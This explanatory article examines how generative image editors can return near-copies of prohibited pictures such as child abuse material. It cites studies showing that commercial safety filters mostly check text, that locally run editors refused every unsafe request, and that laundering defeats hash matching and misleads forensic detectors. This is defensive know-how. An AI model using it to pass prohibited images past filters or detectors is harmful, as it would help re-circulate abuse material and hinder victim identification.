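# Screening uploads and outputs when image editors can return near-copies of prohibited pictures

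## How a real picture can come back as a "generated" one

A generative image editor takes a picture and a written instruction and draws a new picture. Companies offer these editors inside chat assistants and as services for other programs. The model usually redraws the whole image, so the result counts as AI output even when it looks the same as the original photograph. This is a safety problem when the law or the service's rules prohibit the photograph. According to *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the safety mechanisms on the main commercial platforms deal mostly with the text of a request and largely overlook the picture that comes with it.

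In a harmless case from October 2026, an investigative reporter at WANF, an Atlanta television station, posted on social media about covering the Enron scandal 25 years earlier and included an old picture. According to FTVLive's *That Pesky AI Label* (2026), an item on a television news blog, the reporter had apparently used AI to improve the blurry original, and a "Made with AI" tag appeared beneath the picture. The reporter deleted the post and put it up again with the blurry version. The tag was correct that AI software had handled the file, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the real scene was made up.

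An editor that improves a photograph writes a new file. Its pixels differ slightly from the original's, the camera's metadata may not survive, and the provider may add its own markers. OpenAI marks the images its tools generate with metadata in the C2PA format, an open standard for recording where a file came from, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself. When OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata, with its earlier model DALL·E 3, it marked edited images as well as new ones. So OpenAI's public checking tool looks for signs that the company's software "processed" a file. A positive result identifies the software, but OpenAI warns that it does not confirm that the content is accurate or shown in the right context.

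### Near-copies, alterations and inventions

A *near-copy* is an output that a viewer would take for the same picture as the input, although its pixels differ. *Laundering* means passing a real picture through a generative model so that the result looks the same but appears to be synthetic. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for compressing a photograph into a model's internal code and decoding it with no other change. The wider sense is more useful to a company that runs an editor, since a plain request for better quality can also produce a near-copy. The output does not depend on the user's motive, although the word "laundering" suggests bad intent.

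A near-copy differs from a *fully synthetic* picture, which a model generates from random noise and a text prompt, with no input picture. It also differs from a harmful alteration, in which the model adds new prohibited content to a picture that was acceptable before. The best-known examples of harmful alteration come from "nudify" tools, which synthetically remove the clothing from a picture that the user uploads, as *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, faced a backlash in January 2026 because it had let users generate sexually explicit images of women and minors, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*.

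Effective screening depends on where the prohibited content enters. When an editor nudifies a picture, the upload may be an ordinary holiday photograph, and the prohibited content enters with the instruction and becomes visible in the output. When the output is a near-copy, the upload already contains the prohibited content. The instruction may be as bland as "improve the image quality", and a filter that checks only the instruction would find nothing to block. Some requests combine the two, as when an offender uploads an existing abuse picture and has the model turn it into a worse one.

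Reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) give some idea of how often prohibited pictures reach AI tools as uploads. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and concerned suspected abuse material in training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page that breaks down the rest, lists more than 145,000 reports of users who used AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, with no text prompt included. In at least 30,000 more, users uploaded a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material, and at least 7,000 concern people who generated or possessed it. In over 200,000 further reports, NCMEC could not tell how the AI had been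 used. None of these categories separates near-copies from heavier alterations, so the number of near-copies is unknown, but uploads of existing abuse files are clearly common.

### Why it matters that a picture counts as generated

The simplest way to recognise a known prohibited picture is to compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and look it up on a list. With an exact hash, any change to the file gives a different string, so a near-copy that an editor returns as a new file never matches the original. Resizing or re-saving a picture without AI has the same effect, so services also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly.

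People who handle reports use the AI-generated label to decide what to look at first. A photograph of abuse may show a child who needs rescue now, whereas a wholly invented picture may show no actual child. NCMEC says labelling AI content is critical to how police sort and investigate reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted reports had flagged just over 11,000. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give several possible reasons for missing labels, including an understandable fear of marking something as AI when a child may be in imminent danger. They also report anecdotally that some technology companies treat AI-generated sexual material involving fictional minors as a lower priority for their safety teams.

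A laundered photograph of a real child could therefore end up in the wrong queue. Mandelli and colleagues warn that investigators and moderators who rely on synthetic-image detectors might believe such a picture to be synthetic and "lower their guard". Their experiments tested only detectors, so the warning about human behaviour is a reasonable inference. How far it applies also depends on the detector. *TGIF2* (2026), which presents a dataset of AI-edited photographs, notes that real images can set off detectors after a generative model has processed them, even if what they show hasn't changed. A newer detector in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) was much less affected, correctly recognising 97.9% of real photographs before one such operation and 95.5% after it.

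The label also lets a user argue in defence that the picture shows nobody real. In the United States, that claim can matter a great deal legally. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Circuit Judge Lee, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court has allowed governments to punish people for possessing abuse pictures of actual children, even at home, but has treated "virtual" pictures differently. *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) quotes a news report on the outcome of that appeal, according to which the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-made abuse images at home if they depict no real person. A near-copy of a photograph does depict a real person, but someone who has only the AI-labelled output and not the original may struggle to prove it.

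### Which pictures are prohibited, and where the harm lies

Four kinds of material come up most often in this connection, and the reasons for prohibiting them differ.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. Making such a photograph involved a crime against a child, and the picture's continued existence and each further copy add to the harm. NCMEC describes one child whose pictures have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files submitted to it. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, only 48% were unique. A near-copy prolongs the harm because the child remains as recognisable as before. Even an innocent instruction does not make it acceptable for a service to return a sharper version of the picture.

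*Non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) means sexual or nude pictures, real or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. When a real picture shows an adult, the harm usually comes from its circulation. The same photograph may be proper on the phone of the person who took it and a serious violation on a stranger's, and the two copies can't be told apart by their pixels. A fabricated picture can do harm from the moment someone makes it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict.

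*Terrorist propaganda* is dangerous mainly when it circulates, because it is made to recruit, frighten or instruct. A near-copy conveys the message as effectively as the original. But journalists, researchers and courts have good reasons to keep such pictures and even edit them, for instance to blur a victim's face before publication.

*Copyrighted photographs* are harmless in themselves, and the wrong lies in copying or using them without permission. An editor that returns a near-copy may help someone pass off a photographer's work as new AI output, but the person who uploads a professional photograph often owns it or has paid for a licence.

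Recognising a CSAM photograph is therefore enough for a service to refuse the request. For the other kinds of picture, recognition may not be enough, because the decision may also depend on who is asking and what they intend to do with the result.

### The path of a request and its four checkpoints

A user of an online editor uploads a picture and types an instruction. The service passes both to the model, the model produces an output, and the service delivers it. A check can catch a prohibited picture at four points on this path.

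- **The upload.** *Input screening* examines the picture, or the text, before the model generates anything. A picture classifier at this point can catch a prohibited photograph whatever the instruction is, but it does not know what the user wants done with it.
- **The upload read together with the instruction.** *Joint screening* judges the two as one request. It can tell a wish to blur a wounded face from a wish to make the wound more prominent.
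- **The output.** *Output screening* examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It is the last chance to catch an alteration that nobody foresaw from the request. A near-copy shows here much the same content as it did at the upload.
- **A comparison with known images.** A *similarity check* tests whether a picture matches one on a *hash list*, a shared register of fingerprints of confirmed prohibited pictures. A service can run it on the upload and again on the output, and it can also compare the output with its own input to see whether the model has changed anything that matters.

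The last of these works only if somebody has found the picture before. At the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding it, so a match is strong evidence. A photograph that an abuser took yesterday will not be on the list, so only the other checkpoints can stop it.

All four assume that users reach the model through a company. But people can also download a model and run it themselves, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that users can then disable the built-in filters with minor changes to the code. Yang and colleagues ran one of Alibaba's Qwen image-editing models on their own machines and sent it 5,940 requests, many of them with unsafe pictures or openly harmful instructions, and the model refused none of them.

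### Counting the errors

A *false positive* occurs when a check flags a picture that is not prohibited, and a *miss* occurs when it lets a prohibited picture through. *Over-refusal* occurs when the service blocks a request that its rules allow. A false positive normally leads to over-refusal, but a service can also over-refuse after identifying a picture correctly, for example by turning away a user who wants to mask the violent part of a photograph.

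The experiment by Yang and colleagues provides counts for each of these. They used 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures from 11 categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. With each picture they sent three *neutral edits*, which were instructions with no harmful wording (improve the quality, adjust the brightness, crop), and three *risk-reducing edits*, which asked the editor to blur or obscure sensitive content. This made 990 requests for each combination of picture type and edit type. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google editor from 2025, converted from percentages back to numbers of requests.

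| 990 requests of each type | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit of a safe picture | 885 | 105 (false positives) |
| Neutral edit of an unsafe picture | 750 (misses) | 240 |
| Risk-reducing edit of an unsafe picture | 790 | 200 (over-refusals) |

The false positive rate is 105 out of 990, or 10.6%, and the miss rate is 750 out of 990, or 75.8%. The researchers could observe only whether the system returned a picture, so these error rates apply to the whole service, not to any single checkpoint.

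Calling the 750 "misses" also assumes a rule against even neutral edits of unsafe pictures, which Yang and colleagues concede is debatable. Brightening a violent photograph may create no new harm, since the violence is already in the picture, but refusing may keep the service from helping to spread it. There is no such doubt about CSAM, but it was not one of the 11 categories, and its miss rate could be very different.

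Most automatic checks produce a score, and the company blocks anything above a cut-off it chooses. A stricter cut-off reduces misses but adds false positives. The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of pictures. The safe pictures in the table came from the same 11 categories as the unsafe ones, so many of them touched on sensitive themes. When Yang and colleagues instead requested neutral and risk-reducing edits of 200 everyday photographs, the Google editor blocked 3.6% of the requests and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini blocked 0.7%. At those rates, a service handling a million such requests a day would wrongly block 36,000 with the first system and 7,000 with the second.

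## How an editing model produces a near-copy

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture appears. Image editors can use the same process in *image-to-image* mode, starting from a supplied picture instead of pure noise. Whether the result is a near-copy depends mainly on how much of that picture reaches the model and how much the user asks it to change.

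### Encoding, adding noise, denoising and decoding

The design behind Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download, comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They observed that most of the data in a digital picture describes details too fine for people to notice. A diffusion model that works on pixels spends much of its computing time on those details. *Latent diffusion* avoids this by working on a compressed code, the *latent*. When a user supplies a photograph, the software goes through four steps:

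1. An encoder network compresses the photograph into a latent. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, so 512 by 512 pixels become a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The latent holds 16,384 numbers, where the photograph had 786,432.
2. The software adds random noise to the latent.
3. A denoising network estimates the noise and removes part of it, then repeats this many times. At each step it also takes in the user's prompt, through a mechanism (cross-attention) that links parts of the picture to words in the text.
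4. A decoder network turns the cleaned latent back into pixels.

The denoising network learns from a very large number of pictures. The training software adds a known amount of noise to each picture's latent, and the network estimates that noise. The training error is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. To make this error small, the network has to learn what pictures usually look like, which lets it fill in plausible details where noise has hidden the real ones.

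### Starting from a photograph

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced the method of starting from a noised input. They wanted people without artistic training to be able to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures. They added enough noise to a stroke painting to hide the crude brushwork but not the layout, and then let an existing diffusion model remove the noise. The model needed no extra training for this. Meng and colleagues worked directly on pixels, but the same method works on latents. The formula for the noised input is:

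x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the supplied picture, or its latent, and ε is random noise, drawn separately from a standard normal distribution for each number in x_0. The position on the noise schedule is t, and Stable Diffusion's schedule has 1,000 steps. As t rises, ᾱ_t (read "alpha bar") falls from 1 towards 0. Its square root is the weight of the picture in the mixture, and √(1 − ᾱ_t) is the weight of the noise. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so noise gradually replaces the picture as t rises.

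The user sets the starting point with the *strength*, a number from 0 to 1. At strength 0.3, the process starts 30% of the way up the schedule, and the model runs only about 30% of the usual denoising steps.

The weights follow from Stable Diffusion's published noise schedule. Each step adds noise with variance β, which rises from 0.00085 at the first step to 0.012 at the last, with the values of √β evenly spaced. ᾱ_t is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t.

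| Strength | Weight of the picture, √ᾱ_t | Weight of the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A faint trace of the input remains even at strength 1. Mandelli and colleagues likewise remark that the noise does not completely destroy the input.

These weights apply to each number in the latent separately, so they understate how much of the scene survives. At strength 0.5, the noise outweighs the picture in every cell. But averaging over 100 neighbouring cells shrinks the noise tenfold, to about 0.09, while a shape that fills all 100 cells keeps its weight of 0.53. The outline of a person against a wall can therefore survive noise that wipes out lettering or skin texture. The model replaces the lost details with invented ones.

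Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise made their results look more like photographs but less like the strokes the user had painted. For reasonable inputs, starting between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way up the noise schedule worked well. This trade-off arises because a stroke painting does not look like a photograph. When the input is already a photograph, an output made with little noise can be both realistic and faithful to the input.

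There is also a proven limit on how far the output can move from the input. For any chosen probability below 1, the squared distance between them stays within a bound that grows with the noise and shrinks to zero as the noise does. The proof covers a version of the method that works on pixels, so it doesn't account for the changes that an encoder and decoder make.

### What the autoencoder round trip keeps and discards

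At strength 0, the model adds no noise and runs no denoising steps. The image only passes through the encoder and decoder, which together form an *autoencoder*. Mandelli and colleagues call this *autoencoder round trip* laundering, and point out that the prompt then has no effect on the result. At low strengths the prompt has some influence, but it is limited because the model runs only a few denoising steps.

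The autoencoder's training affects which parts of a picture survive encoding and decoding. Rombach and colleagues trained theirs with two main measures. The first compares the copy with the original by visual features that matter to human viewers. The second uses another network, which is trained to distinguish small patches of the copy from patches of real pictures, and this pushes the decoder towards crisp, natural texture. A copy can score well on both without reproducing the exact grain of the original. It preserves people, their poses, the objects around them and the layout of the room, but its finest detail is partly the decoder's approximation.

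Some of that fine detail comes from the camera. The light-sensitive elements on a sensor differ slightly in how they respond to light, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every photograph the camera takes. Each exposure also adds random noise. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why an autoencoder weakens both. They treat a photograph as the sum of a meaningful scene and sensor noise. If the latent records the scene but not the noise, the decoder's best output under squared error is the average of all the photographs that fit the latent. The noise differs between these photographs, so averaging mostly cancels it out.

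Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the latent is not guaranteed to hold, and that modern autoencoders are not trained only to minimize squared error. But their measurements fit the explanation. When they passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without diffusion, the copying error increased with the amount of fine detail in the picture (correlation 0.94).

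The autoencoder also affects edits that should change only a small part of a picture. In *inpainting*, a user marks an area for the model to fill. Nebioglu and colleagues show a portrait in which the marked area covered the nose, but the edit also slightly distorted the region around an eye because the decoder redrew every pixel, including those the user wanted to keep. The researchers also measured how the balance of coarse and fine detail shifted in the unmarked background. The round trip through the autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of the shift, and denoising added only 1.6%. The shift is hard to see, but forensic detectors often use it as a sign that a picture is synthetic.

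Mandelli and colleagues tested how much of the camera's trace remains, using software that identifies which of 28 camera models took a photograph. The software was right for 96% of the original photographs, but for only 39% to 57% after a round trip, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Random guessing would be right less than 4% of the time, so a good part of the trace survived. A viewer would still see the same person in the same room, but an investigator would have weaker evidence connecting the picture to a suspect's camera.

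### Editors that follow instructions

Strength is a crude control for editing because the noise covers the whole picture. A strength high enough to replace a shirt may also alter the face. Most users would also rather state a change ("remove the hat") than describe the whole finished picture. InstructPix2Pix was the first model that learned to edit from human instructions, according to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024).

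Training such a model requires many pairs of pictures that differ only in the way an instruction specifies. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, produced these pairs with other AI models. They trained the language model GPT-3 on 700 examples they had written by hand, so that it could turn a caption into an instruction and a new caption. For instance, from "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it could produce the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the matching caption. Stable Diffusion then generated a picture for each caption.

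Given the captions "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" separately, Stable Diffusion may draw two quite different animals. Brooks and colleagues therefore used a technique that reuses some of the first picture's internal attention patterns in the second, so that the rest of the scene stays similar. They generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions and kept those in which the change in the pictures matched the change in the words. The final collection had more than 450,000 examples. A model trained on such pairs learns to carry out the instruction and copy everything else.

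InstructPix2Pix handles the user's photograph differently from SDEdit. The new picture starts as noise, but at every denoising step the network also receives the latent of the original photograph, with no noise added. The network can therefore consult the face while it redraws the shirt. Two settings control the balance, as this slightly shortened version of the formula shows:

ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s_I · [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T · [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

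Each e is an estimate that guides the denoising. The network makes one estimate without the photograph or the instruction, one with only the photograph I, and one with both the photograph and the instruction T, where ∅ marks a missing input. The first bracket isolates the photograph's influence, and the second isolates what the instruction adds. Raising s_I brings the output closer to the photograph, and raising s_T makes it follow the instruction more strictly. If the instruction asks for very little, the second bracket should be small, so the photograph largely determines the result.

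Newer editors combine picture generation with a *vision-language model*, which interprets pictures and text together. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In Qwen-Image-Edit, a vision-language model encodes the picture and the instruction, and a diffusion network uses that encoding to draw the new picture. Models such as BAGEL learn to interpret and generate pictures within one system. OpenAI and Google do not release their commercial editors for inspection, so outside researchers have to judge them by their outputs.

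Developers want editors of any design to change only what the user asks them to change. Jiang and colleagues call this *visual consistency*. If a user wants a cotton shirt turned into silk, a good editor changes the fabric and its sheen but preserves the person's identity, the lighting and the surroundings. *GEditBench v2* tests this with 1,200 requests in 23 categories, modelled on requests people post online. Jiang and colleagues gave "enhancement" its own category because it is so useful in practice. Enhancement includes removing blur, noise or haze, rescuing overexposed pictures and restoring old photographs.

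When a user asks an editing model to enhance a picture, the ideal output is a near-copy that shows the same people in the same scene more clearly. Improving models for this legitimate use therefore also makes their near-copies of prohibited pictures more accurate, unless a separate check stops the request. Jiang and colleagues find that current models still make unrequested changes, but the companies are working to reduce them.

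OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the model as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos and at following instructions over several rounds of editing, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes edits that retain more of the original's details. In November, Google moved its Google Pics service to a new model, Nano Banana 2.1. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the service had become less likely to make edits users hadn't asked for. These are mostly the companies' own descriptions. People create more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image models, counting both new pictures and edits.

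### How faithful commercial editors are

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Prompt Is Enough*, measured how closely six OpenAI and Google models could reproduce a photograph. They took 100 everyday photographs from a standard research collection and made three versions of each, each with a different kind of hidden watermark. They then asked every model to reproduce each version faithfully, which gave 300 outputs per model and 1,800 in all. The watermarks often became unreadable, even in outputs that closely resembled their inputs.

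One of their measures was the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, or PSNR. It compares two pictures pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close a copy is to the original, in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a closer copy. It compares 255, the highest value a colour channel can have in an ordinary digital picture, with the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching values in the two pictures. A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 levels out of 255, and 14 dB to about 51 levels.

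The other main measure, the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), compares small matching windows of the two pictures:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

In this formula, μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness of the two windows, and σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances, which reflect contrast. The covariance σ_xy shows whether the windows grow lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the division stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for a picture is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1.

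The table also gives similarity scores from CLIP, a model that represents what a picture shows as a list of numbers. These scores depend more on a picture's subject than on its exact pixels.

| Model | Mean PSNR (dB) | Typical difference for that PSNR (levels out of 255) | Mean SSIM | Mean CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 14.0 | 51 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 15.1 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
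| GPT Image 2 | 17.0 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Nano Banana | 20.5 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 25.9 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 30.3 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Google's models clearly reproduced pixels more faithfully than OpenAI's. Nano Banana 2's outputs stayed closely aligned with the originals. GPT Image 2 preserved the content of the scene but visibly changed exposure, contrast, texture and areas that looked like text. It sometimes brightened dark pictures or sharpened blurry ones, as if repairing them. Automatic measures that rate a picture's quality without comparing it to the original sometimes gave higher scores to these more heavily altered versions.

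However, a low PSNR does not rule out a near-copy. When the researchers rescaled the contrast of the photographs, the PSNR was about 14 dB, the same as for GPT Image 1. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees gave about 10 dB. A viewer would normally recognise the original after either change. A slight shift in brightness or position across the whole picture lowers PSNR substantially, but a small change to the eyes that turns one person into another may barely affect it.

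OpenAI's editor did better in human ratings. *MIEScore* (2026) reports how people rated 12 editing models on 16 kinds of task, including how well each model preserved important attributes of the source pictures. GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image were the three steadiest models. The tasks involved combining several source pictures, so the ratings are not directly comparable with the reproduction test, but they suggest that an editor can change many pixel values and still keep what people care about in a picture.

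The reproduction test also differs from everyday editing because the researchers explicitly asked for a faithful result. *SatEdit* (2026) includes a test closer to ordinary use. Each model had to change one marked object, and the researchers calculated PSNR only for the area outside it. Nano Banana 2 again altered the surroundings least, and GPT Image 2 also preserved them well. The test used only 20 pictures because the commercial models cost money to run and the researchers wanted only a rough comparison. Small differences between the models therefore mean little.

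Yang, Li and colleagues found that in both OpenAI's and Google's series, each newer model they tested scored higher on PSNR and SSIM than the one before it. They did not test ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Nano Banana 2.1.

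## Why forensic tools can mistake a laundered photograph for a synthetic one

Most forensic detectors classify an image as either real or synthetic. A near-copy fits neither category well, because a camera recorded the scene but a generative model produced the pixels. In 2024, Mandelli and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first in-depth study of this problem. Later work has shown that the result depends largely on which detector an investigator uses.

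### Traces of the decoder

Many detectors rely on regular patterns too faint for people to see. The Fourier transform reveals them by splitting a picture into repeating patterns, from broad shading to fine grain, and measuring the strength of each. An image model's decoder enlarges a small latent into a full-size picture, and the enlarging steps tend to leave marks at regular intervals, which appear as sharp peaks in the Fourier spectrum. According to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025), the peaks usually come from patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels.

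A photograph straight from a camera normally has no such peaks, but it acquires them when it passes through an autoencoder, even if the model does no denoising. The 2025 study found them in photographs that had gone through Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder, although they were fainter than in fully synthetic pictures. Peaks are only part of the explanation, since most of the detectors in that study did not depend on them.

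In 2024, Mandelli and colleagues tested how a detector trained only on real and fully synthetic faces would respond to laundered photographs. The detector scores 800 small squares from random places in a picture, which makes the result depend less on what the picture shows. It then averages the highest 600 scores and labels the picture synthetic if the average is above zero. The researchers passed about a thousand real portraits through the autoencoders of four Stable Diffusion versions at strength 0, and the detector labeled the large majority of the copies synthetic.

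### A test that separates laundered from invented pictures

The Fourier spectra suggested a remedy. Apart from the peaks, a laundered photograph's spectrum looked very much like a real photograph's, with most of its energy in the broad patterns. The spectra of fully synthetic pictures were generally more spread out. Mandelli and colleagues therefore built a test with two stages:

1. A *synthetic-image detector* separates real photographs from everything that has passed through a generative model, including laundered photographs.
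2. A *laundering detector* examines only the pictures that the synthetic-image detector has flagged, and decides whether each is laundered or fully synthetic.

The test was evaluated on 1,081 real portraits, four laundered copies of each, and roughly 1,200 fully synthetic faces. The synthetic-image detector, now also trained on laundered pictures, flagged every laundered copy, but it also wrongly flagged 62 of the real portraits (5.74%).

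The laundering detector had an AUC (*area under the curve*) of 0.994, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen laundered picture a higher score than a randomly chosen fully synthetic one 99.4% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. At its standard cut-off, the detector caught 94.8% of the laundered pictures and mislabelled 2.9% of the fully synthetic ones as laundered.

These rates would make the test useful for deciding what to examine first. Suppose a detector has labelled 10,000 files synthetic, and 100 of them are really laundered photographs. The laundering detector would find about 95 of the 100 and also flag about 287 of the other 9,900. Only one in four flagged files would be a laundered photograph, but investigators could start with 382 files instead of 10,000.

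Ordinary resizing made the laundering detector less reliable. At the same cut-off, it caught only 62.2% of laundered pictures after shrinking. It caught 98.8% after enlargement, but false alarms rose to 14%. The AUC stayed at 0.97 or above in both cases, so the scores still separated the two groups well, and a different cut-off would have recovered much of the loss. But an investigator may not know how often a file has been resized. JPEG compression had little effect.

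The study also has gaps that matter for real investigations. It evaluated the laundering detector without the 62 real portraits that the first stage had wrongly flagged, so the detector's response to such pictures is unknown. The laundered pictures used for training and testing came from the same four Stable Diffusion versions. The study deliberately left out every strength above 0, and therefore most of what people do with image editors.

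Laundering also made camera-model identification less accurate. Mandelli and colleagues compare the reduced accuracy to a random guess, but it was still far above chance.

### Newer detectors disagree

In 2026, Nebioglu and colleagues tested four other detectors on real photographs that had been passed through an autoencoder but not otherwise altered. The detectors classified between 61% and 94% of the photographs as fake.

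To interpret these rates, it helps to know how often each detector flags untouched photographs. The paper gives this directly for one detector, Corvi2023, which looks for frequency patterns and flagged about 1%. For the others, it follows from their published scores on a test with equal numbers of real and fake pictures:

false-alarm rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

SPAI is a detector that learns the normal spectrum of real pictures and flags departures from it. It caught 74.4% of fakes (its recall) and had an accuracy of 66.1%, which implies that it also flagged about 42% of real pictures. It flagged 61% of the laundered photographs, but it would have flagged many of them without laundering. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of the photographs before the round trip and 91% after it, so the round trip accounts for almost all of its false alarms.

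Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, got nearly the opposite result with a simpler kind of detector. They took four recent vision models trained on enormous picture collections for general use, including Meta's DINOv3. They left these models unchanged, or "frozen", and trained only one small layer on top to separate photographs from Stable Diffusion pictures. On four collections of pictures from the web, the DINOv3 version was right 94% of the time on average, compared with 85% for DDA, the best specialised detector.

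Yet these simple detectors flagged only 0.4% to 17% of photographs that had merely passed through an autoencoder. DDA, whose developers trained it to treat such copies as fakes, unsurprisingly flagged 68% to 99.7% of them. Effort, a detector built on the older vision model CLIP, flagged 51% to 68%. A detector based on a large vision model may therefore still classify a laundered photograph as synthetic.

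Zhou and colleagues think the frozen models learned to recognise AI-generated pictures because so many were already on the web when developers collected the training data. They compared the usual DINOv3, trained on web images, with a version trained only on satellite images. The first detected 89.5% of the generated pictures in one collection, and the second detected 12.1%. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If they are right, such a detector recognises features that generated pictures share, and a photograph that has only been through a decoder has few of them.

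A second explanation is that an autoencoder leaves its traces chiefly in an image's fine detail. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva combined the broad patterns of a photograph with the fine detail of a regenerated copy, and vice versa. Their DINOv3 detector's verdict depended mostly on the broad patterns, which is why the round trip barely affected it.

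*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested how much the training matters by comparing several detectors built on the same frozen DINOv3 model. The detectors examined 1,000 photographs that had gone once through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2. Those trained on AI-generated pictures flagged 15% to 25% of the copies, while those trained on real photographs and their round-trip copies flagged 32% to 98%. The choice of layer also made a large difference. The detector that flagged 98% used DINOv3's intermediate layers, and a matching detector that used only the final layer flagged 50%.

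| Detector | Tested by | Untouched photographs flagged | Flagged after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | Nebioglu and colleagues | 1% | 91% |
| DDA | Nebioglu and colleagues | 3% | 94% |
| C2P-CLIP, based on CLIP | Nebioglu and colleagues | 27% | 68% |
| SPAI | Nebioglu and colleagues | 42% | 61% |
| DDA | Zhou and colleagues | not given | 68–99.7% |
| Effort | Zhou and colleagues | not given | 51–68% |
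| Four frozen vision models | Zhou and colleagues | not given | 0.4–17% |
| DINOv3 detector | Cozzolino and colleagues | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| DINOv3, trained on AI pictures | Pandey | 4–5% | 15–25% |
| DINOv3, trained on round-trip copies | Pandey | 4–5% | 32–98% |

The researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag a photograph that has only made the round trip. Nebioglu and colleagues treat it as real, so they count a flag as an error. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a fake and describe the frozen models as "essentially blind" to it. The same behaviour could therefore score badly in one paper and well in the other. The better standard depends on the user. A picture editor checking that a file came unaltered from a camera would want the flag, while an investigator looking for real victims could be misled by it.

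The low rates for frozen vision models apply only to the pure round trip. Cozzolino and colleagues also regenerated 1,000 photographs with two Stable Diffusion models. They worked backwards from each photograph to a noisier version from which the model could almost reproduce it, then denoised that version. Their detector's average score moved into the synthetic range, although the copies still looked nearly identical to the originals. Mandelli and colleagues left a similar case for future work. Diffusion-based editors that follow instructions also run a denoising process, so even the newest detectors may classify their near-copies as synthetic. None of these studies tested near-copies from current commercial editors.

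### What a decoder trace can establish

Pandey also examined whether the trace can identify the software that produced a picture. The method relies on the fact that a picture that has already been through a decoder changes very little when it goes through the same autoencoder again. A fresh photograph changes more, because it has never had to fit what that decoder can draw. The score for a picture v is:

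s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

R(v) is a round-trip copy of the picture v, and φ is the list of numbers that represents a picture in an intermediate layer of DINOv3. The cosine between φ(v) and φ(R(v)) is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. A high score means that the copy barely differs from the picture, which suggests that the picture had already been through that decoder.

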